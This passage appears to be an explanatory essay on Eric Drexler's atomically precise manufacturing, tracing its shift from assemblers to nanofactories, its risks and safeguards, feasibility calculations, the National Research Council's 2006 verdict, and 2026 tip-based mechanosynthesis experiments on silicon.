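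Drexler told Open Philanthropy that "molecular manufacturing" and APM are roughly synonymous. The Royal Society had reported that it saw no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that the machines of molecular manufacturing were possible. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether this criticism applied to APM, because the Royal Society seemed to have had the 1986 assemblers in mind. Distinguishing APM from those assemblers is a reasonable defense against complaints about roaming robots, but not against Smalley's doubt about how many reactions a machine can guide, which applies to a factory as much as to an assembler.

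"Universal assembler" was a section heading in *Engines of Creation*. Drexler said in 2015 that he had never meant a device able to make any possible object, and that critics such as Smalley had attacked this impossibly strong claim. Smalley exaggerated the book's claim, but not by much. The book says that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist", but also that they could build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist".

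APM requires less versatility from each device than Drexler's 1986 proposal, in which the assembler itself was general-purpose. Each small mechanism would specialize in particular molecules for efficiency, and a factory would be general-purpose because it contained many kinds of mechanism.

### From assemblers to factories

*Book Review* explains two of the good engineering reasons for this change. Enclosing a molecule in a tube limits its random motion more effectively than holding it at the end of an arm. If the layout of a production line determines the order of operations, each device also doesn't need its own general-purpose computer, a part that made up most of the atoms in the 1986 assembler.

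The factory also can't move. It depends on people for its power, cooling and chemicals, so Drexler could drop the small free-standing replicator and the need for any device to copy itself.

But Drexler kept the claim of rapid growth. A nanofactory could make the parts of another nanofactory, most likely as several large pieces that fit together. He estimated in 2015 that a meter-scale factory with enough energy and cooling could do this in about 1,000 seconds, the same time he gave in 1986 for an assembler to copy itself. If each new factory started work immediately and supplies kept up, one factory could become about a thousand in less than three hours. *Nanosystems* gave a more cautious figure, listing production systems that could double their capital stock in under 10,000 seconds.

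Lewis writes that the move from assemblers to factories was clearly complete by 1992, when *Nanosystems* described an example factory in Chapter 14. This slightly overstates the change, because the book also described a "minimal" assembler and Drexler defended assemblers in April 2003. The next year, he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, collected the arguments for factories and against assemblers in the paper "Safe exponential manufacturing".

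The new name therefore did not refer to a new machine. The substantial change was the factory, which Drexler had described in print 21 years before *Radical Abundance*. McCray similarly wrote in 2013 that APM at its core "harkens back" to the earlier program. He also thought "manufacturing" was a good choice because it suggests industry and jobs.

### Gray goo, misuse and enthusiasm

Once Drexler gave up free-standing replicators, he could reject the gray goo story more firmly. He told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that the story had "nothing to do with" factory-style machinery, and that APM carried no risk of large-scale unintended physical consequences because someone would have to make a dangerous product on purpose.

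This argument is convincing about accidents, since a factory that runs out of feedstock stops, but it doesn't rule out gray goo. Drexler and Phoenix both accept that runaway replicators are physically possible, and Phoenix thinks someone will probably try to make them eventually. Both think other dangers are more likely and will come sooner.

The main risk is weapons. A country with nanofactories could design and test new weapons quickly, then make them cheaply in great numbers from common materials. Open Philanthropy guessed that drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium would be especially worrying. The Oxford Martin School's *Don't count on nanotechnology to find the 'fix' for C02 emissions*, a report on a talk Drexler gave, also mentions a potential arms race. The rapid growth that Drexler kept makes the technology dangerous in this case, because a small group with one unrestricted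 factory could soon have many.

Drexler's proposed safeguard is a restricted nanofactory that can make only a narrow range of products. He thought a well-designed one would be very hard to convert into an unrestricted one without tools that were already as capable. But he said current policy cannot effectively stop someone from developing a nanofactory independently, so the safeguard works only if everyone who builds one agrees to restrict it. He therefore recommended that countries develop the technology together and in the open.

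He worried about his admirers as well. In *Radical Abundance* he asks any reader who feels the urge to share their excitement to "please lie down until the urge passes". He explains that almost all grand ideas with excited promoters turn out to be wrong, so people usually have good reason to ignore them. He wanted supporters to correct mistakes and stick to fundamentals. According to Fourmilab's review, the book is so reserved that much of it reads like a think-tank white paper.

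The advice was sensible, but the title of Drexler's book, *Radical Abundance*, made it hard to follow. In his Guardian article, Drexler suggested that APM could raise everyone's standard of living above that of today's richest nations and help remove a trillion tons of carbon dioxide from the air. He had told Forbes that the technology was "emphatically not around the corner", but the Groningen article, published seven months later, begins by announcing a revolution around the corner.

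### Who took up the new name

The roadmap had already attracted people who might have avoided a project on assemblers. Its steering committee included the prominent chemists Paul Alivisatos, Charles Lieber and Fraser Stoddart, and the skeptical physicist Richard Jones took part in the workshops. They didn't have to endorse a nanofactory, because the 2007 definition covered work that many of them were already doing.

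The name had its biggest success when the US Department of Energy (DOE) issued a funding call with a section on APM. Zyvex Labs, a company that had helped produce the roadmap, celebrated the call in *A Milestone for Funding of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, saying that no US funding agency had explicitly offered money to develop APM before. The Foresight Institute reprinted part of the call, which included positional assembly by microscope tips or by molecular machines. Positional assembly is much closer to Drexler's proposal than the self-assembly study that Congress ordered in 2003.

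The department's definition differs slightly from Drexler's. In a 2018 funding topic, DOE defined APM as production that leaves every atom in its specified place, with no defects, and cited the 2007 roadmap. This is stricter about defects than the roadmap, whose editors were willing to include a complex structure of 10,000 atoms with a few defects. But DOE's definition doesn't mention nanoscale machinery, cheap feedstocks or large output, so read literally, it would include a perfect crystal grown by any method.

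Funding was also modest. The DOE infographic *Atomically Precise Manufacturing (APM)* reports $18.2 million in grants to universities and small businesses, and lists DNA origami among the research. The NNI's federal budget was more than $1.5 billion in 2015 alone. Sandia National Laboratories adopted a variant of the term, "atomically precise advanced manufacturing", for its work on atomic-scale electronic devices. Open Philanthropy found little explicit academic interest in APM and no consensus on whether it was feasible.

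It's hard to tell how much the name helped. Three DOE-funded national laboratories had hosted the roadmap workshops, so the department may have come to the subject through its own researchers. Still, a federal agency had funded some work on positional assembly under Drexler's preferred term, which he had not achieved under the old ones.

Drexler changed the name again in 2024. In March he published an online article about "atomically-precise mass fabrication". The email edition was titled *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, and the web version became *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*. By December, according to *Drexler's Nanotech Software* (2024), he was calling APM "generative nanotechnology", having returned to the word "nanotechnology" eleven years after giving it up. He still explained in a footnote that his machines would not pick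 up individual atoms, and he asked readers not to revive the "pointless, toxic controversy" over tiny fingers.

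## The argument that it can be built, and the evidence so far

There is no nanofactory to test, so Drexler argues from physics that one could be built. In what he calls exploratory engineering, he starts from well-understood physical laws, adds generous design margins, and works out what people could build with better tools. A particle accelerator circling the equator is an easy case. Nobody has built one, but there is little doubt that it would work.

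Drexler's model for this kind of work is the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. According to Fourmilab's account of *Radical Abundance*, Tsiolkovsky had shown by 1903 that a multistage rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit. He did not know how to build the engines, tanks or guidance system, but he could show that no physical law ruled them out and that known materials were good enough.

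The method calculates a lower bound on what a limited set of parts, such as bearings, motors and conveyors, could do. Drexler and Pamlin (2013) explain in *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* that the analysis avoids any structure or effect that physicists don't understand well. A real factory might use different parts and do better. Drexler chose these parts because they are easy to analyze, but he and Pamlin admit that the parts are unsuitable for near-term experiments, since only more advanced tools could make them.

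Tsiolkovsky's work illustrates the method well, but his example is weak evidence that the method gives the right answer here. People remember him because later engineers built the rockets. A National Research Council committee that examined Drexler's work in 2006 also compared it to Tsiolkovsky's, and to studies of space elevators, which depend on materials that are still hypothetical.

### Why guided reactions need no fingers

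Drexler's answer to Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections starts from the fact that reactive molecules bond readily when they meet. To stop them from bonding in the wrong place, the machine mainly has to keep them apart until they are lined up. Each molecule is attached to a larger structure that serves as a handle. The machine moves the handle, and forces among the atoms complete the reaction. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler describes bonding "made reliable by constraining the motions of bound reactive molecules".

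Each molecule needs only one handle, so the fat fingers problem doesn't arise. The sticky fingers problem depends on bond strength. The molecule has to stick to its handle, but if it bonds more strongly to the workpiece, pulling the handle away leaves the molecule in place.

The handle also has to hold still. Heat makes every part vibrate, and a handle that wanders by the length of a bond will hit the wrong atom. For a part with stiffness *k* at temperature *T*, the typical displacement is

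√(k_B*T* ÷ *k*),

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Drexler and Pamlin give 1,000 newtons per meter as a typical stiffness for a part ten nanometers across. At room temperature the displacement is then about 0.002 nanometers, or little more than one percent of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. A mechanism a hundred times less stiff would stray ten times as far, which is still well short of a bond length.

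Richard Jones accepts that Drexler's designs break no physical law but thinks this shaking will make close tolerances very hard to achieve. The formula doesn't show whether he is right, because a working mechanism is a chain of parts and joints, each of which adds some flexibility.

### How fast a factory could work

Small machines work quickly because their parts travel short distances. At the same speed, a part a million times smaller finishes its stroke in a millionth of the time. In *Radical Abundance*, Drexler asks readers to imagine the world enlarged ten million times and slowed by the same factor, so that nanoscale machines look and move like ordinary ones.

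Drexler gave Open Philanthropy some figures in 2015. If a conveyor carries parts one nanometer apart at ten centimeters a second, the number passing each second is

0.1 m/s ÷ 10⁻⁹ m = 10⁸.

He divided this by a hundred to allow for the rest of the factory, which leaves a million operations a second for each device. *Nanosystems* has a similar target and a second one, to make a one-kilogram product in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours).

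A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation adds one atom, the factory needs

5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10⁶ per second × 10⁴ seconds) = 5 × 10¹⁵ devices.

That is five million billion devices, but if each is a cube 100 nanometers on a side, they take up only five cubic centimeters, about a teaspoon. A solid diamond cube of that size has roughly 180 million atoms, so each device could process its own weight in about three minutes. This helps explain Drexler's estimate that a factory could produce the parts for another in 1,000 seconds.

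Drexler and Pamlin describe every step above the molecular scale as assembly. No casting, machining or curing is needed, they say, because suitable surfaces bond when they meet. If each stage doubles the width of the parts, it takes about thirty stages to get from a nanometer to a meter. Each new part contains eight of the previous ones, so the slower machines at later stages handle far fewer pieces.

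The arithmetic shows that throughput alone is no obstacle. It leaves out heat, errors and how anyone would make the first devices.

Heat matters more for some of Drexler's claims than for others. Suppose each operation wastes one electronvolt, about a fifth of the energy of a strong chemical bond. Making the kilogram in 10,000 seconds would then release about 800 watts. *Nanosystems* proposes cooling systems that remove about 100,000 watts from a cubic centimeter, so this looks manageable. But a one-ton factory that copied itself in 1,000 seconds with the same waste per operation would release eight million watts, so Drexler's proviso about energy and cooling is demanding.

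Errors accumulate with the number of steps. If one operation in a billion fails, a part made of a billion atoms has about a 37 percent chance of being perfect. A factory could test small blocks and throw out the bad ones before they reach a larger part, and it could include spares. Even so, its basic reactions would have to be far more reliable than ordinary chemical reactions.

The first devices are the hardest problem, because the factory's parts are the sort of thing only such a factory could make.

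### The National Research Council's verdict

These gaps explain why the National Research Council committee was cautious in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of its review of the NNI. The committee wrote that Drexler's technical arguments "make use of accepted scientific knowledge" and, as Open Philanthropy later noted, did not identify any specific flaw in his calculations. But it concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of such manufacturing systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It also pointed out that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it.

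Drexler summarized the report on his blog, in a passage that The New Atlantis reprinted. He wrote that the committee found that his analysis was based on accepted science and "addresses the major technical questions", that only experiments could answer those questions reliably, and that such research deserved support. Keiper called this a fair summary.

Drexler's account is fair about the recommendation but overstates the committee's opinion of the theory. The committee said that proponents had provided arguments about speed, errors and efficiency, but not that the arguments were good enough. Drexler also left out its observation that most nanoscale scientists and engineers thought it too early to predict what these systems could ultimately do. In 2024 he was still describing the committee's recommendations as "favorable". The committee supported experiments, and wanted the money to go to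 investigators who could produce demonstrations.

### From water to dry machinery

Researchers can try to make the first devices in two ways. The soft route uses molecules such as proteins and DNA that assemble themselves in water. The hard route uses microscope probes to place atoms on solid surfaces. According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler and Jones both consider the soft route more promising, while Philip Moriarty was more enthusiastic about the hard one.

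Drexler would begin with a "3D printer" made of biomolecules. Tiny stepper motors, controlled from outside by light signals, would move its head along three axes in steps of about a nanometer. The head would remove a protective chemical group from a chosen spot on the workpiece, and a building block drifting in the water would then bind there, so the head would not pick anything up. The printer would be too floppy to position small molecules, so it would work with larger blocks.

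These printers would build stiffer and more capable machines, which would build better ones in turn. The hard part is moving from water to dry conditions. In water, random motion carries molecules around and turns them until they fit, and a dry factory would need machinery to do both. Drexler therefore suggests keeping the solvent as long as possible. At an intermediate stage, machines would control a molecule's position while random motion still turned it to the right orientation. He said in 2015 that he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, although a well-organized effort might build them in that time.

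Drexler's more recent statements are optimistic about the start of this route. In his 2024 article, he quoted his 1981 prediction that protein design would open a path to molecular machinery. He said the old obstacle had "melted away" thanks to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, and newer AI models that design proteins. But he also wrote that "the chain of required developments remains long", with several more generations of materials and devices to come.

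Drexler has also worked on the machines this route is meant to lead to. Mindplex's *Launching MSEP* (2025) describes his free software for designing and simulating molecular machines, including a nanoscale differential gear that current chemistry cannot make. Researchers can now design real proteins, but nobody has shown how to get from those to machines like the simulated gear.

Jones's main objection concerns this middle part. Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?* explains that he agrees with Drexler that living cells prove a powerful nanotechnology is possible. But he argues that the cell's machines work by very different physics from steel machine tools. They are soft and depend on the constant jostling of the surrounding water. In Jones's view, Drexler drew the wrong lesson from them. An engineer who gets better at designing proteins learns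 to use the jostling that a dry factory has to suppress.

This weakens the ribosome as evidence that a rigid machine could work at Drexler's speeds. *Nanotechnology's spring* (Works in Progress, 2022) puts a human ribosome's rate at about two amino acids a second, so Drexler's device would have to work half a million times faster. The essay, which is favorable to Drexler, compares the problem to flight, noting that birds proved heavy things could fly, but airplanes work on different principles and machines that flap like birds have never worked well.

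Jones also told Open Philanthropy (2014) that APM was unlikely to outperform organisms at their own tasks. Drexler can accept this, since organisms don't make diamond gears. The doubt about getting from soft machines to hard ones is more serious. Drexler answers that engineers can reduce the solvent gradually, but this is still only an outline.

Moriarty's objection also applies to the hard route. In *Nanotechnology: radical new science or plus ça change?*, an introduction to a public debate at Nottingham, Moriarty (2005) called computer-controlled chemistry on single molecules an "inspiring yet demonstrably valid concept". But he wrote that *Nanosystems* lacked the "low-level machine language", meaning the detailed reactions for each material. The simplest reaction in the book, mechanically pulling a single hydrogen atom off a surface, was still missing.

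He expected such reactions to work for only a narrow range of materials and considered the claim that a nanofactory could make virtually anything "fundamentally flawed". Open Philanthropy wasn't sure that this contradicted Drexler, whose designs also use a limited range of materials. It does conflict with Drexler's broader claim in 2015 that nanofactories could make everything modern industry makes and more. Diamond and a few other solids might replace many of today's materials, but each would need its own set of working reactions.

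### The experiments of 2026

In 2026 CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, published the kind of experiments that Moriarty and the committee had asked for. Its researchers include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who defended Drexler against Smalley in 2001.

The company reversed the usual arrangement of a scanning tunneling microscope, in which a sharp metal tip scans a flat surface. In its version, the moving part is a flat silicon chip, and molecules standing on a silicon wafer beneath it serve as the tips. Each molecule images the chip and also works on it as a tool. The molecule has three legs, a small rigid cage and, at the top, a pair of carbon atoms with an iodine cap.

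Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*. The operators use a voltage to remove the iodine, which leaves the carbon pair highly reactive. They line up the tool with a chosen spot on the chip to within a fraction of an atom's width, switch off the voltage, and push the chip toward the tool until a bond forms. Then they pull the two apart, which either leaves the carbon pair on the chip or, if the silicon gives way first, removes a silicon atom with the tool.

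In the first tool, a germanium atom joined the carbon pair to the cage. The tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 trials, or 54 percent, and in many of the others it removed a silicon atom instead. The researchers then replaced the germanium with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin (−269 °C) and all 100 at 77 kelvin (−196 °C), and it never left its carbon behind. The team used it to cut patterns by removing about ten atoms in sequence. When one operation knocked an extra silicon atom loose on the surface, the operators could remove it with another tool.

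In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) got much better results from the germanium tool by preparing the surface. They covered the silicon with hydrogen, which blocks reactions, and removed two hydrogen atoms where they wanted the carbon to go. They then placed a pair of carbon atoms correctly in 184 of 197 trials at 4 kelvin, and a second pair beside the first in 71 of 73. They also arranged nine pairs (18 carbon atoms) in an X.

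They then built upward, adding a new carbon pair to one already on the surface to make a four-carbon chain. This worked in 45 of 49 trials, and making a second chain next to the first worked in 27 of 32. Multiplying the four success rates gives about a 70 percent chance of completing the whole eight-carbon pattern without a mistake.

These results refute Smalley's claim that fat and sticky fingers are fundamental obstacles. Each reaction needed only one tool, without others to control the neighboring atoms. The tool could also release what it held, and its design determined whether it deposited carbon or removed silicon. The hydrogen experiment supports Drexler's view that the main task is to prevent unwanted bonds, because the same tool became far more reliable once most of the surface could not react.

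The evidence so far does not refute Smalley's more careful argument of 2003, that only a very short list of reactions would work this way. The list is still short. The company has placed carbon pairs on silicon, joined them to other carbon pairs and removed silicon atoms. Cowie and colleagues add that it had also pulled single hydrogen atoms off silicon mechanically. This comes close to the reaction Moriarty said was missing, though *Nanosystems* concentrates on diamond rather than silicon. None of these experiments produced diamond or a moving part.

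The results also support the committee's doubts about relying on calculation. In both papers, the researchers calculated from simplified models that the germanium-carbon bond was slightly stronger than the new silicon-carbon bond, but in practice the germanium bond usually broke first on the prepared surface. A careful designer would avoid reactions that depend on such small differences in bond strength, as the team did with its second tool, but that leaves fewer reactions to choose from.

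Reliability is still far below what Drexler's factory needs, which is a failure rate closer to one in a billion. At 93 percent success per step, a structure needing a hundred steps would come out right about once in a thousand attempts without corrections. Even the perfect run of 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of around three percent. The low temperatures are less of a concern than they might seem, at least for vibration, because by the formula above a part at room temperature shakes only about twice as much as it does at 77 kelvin.

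All of these results come from one company, which has filed patents on the work and keeps the underlying data private.

Speed and scale are much further off. To place one carbon pair, the operators approach in steps of 0.05 nanometers, backing away after each step to take a new image, until something changes. They then move to a fresh molecule because the old one is used up. A factory device would have to reload its tool and repeat the job a million times a second, alongside trillions of others. In *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices*, Schofield, Fisher and colleagues (2025) list writing speed, throughput, positioning and tip reliability as unsolved problems for a related and more established technique, which uses a microscope to remove hydrogen from silicon.

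The best evidence for Drexler's chemistry has therefore come from the hard route, which he thought less promising. The experiments took place in a vacuum, on silicon, with tools chemists had made by ordinary methods, so they do not help answer Jones's question about how to get from proteins in water to dry machinery.
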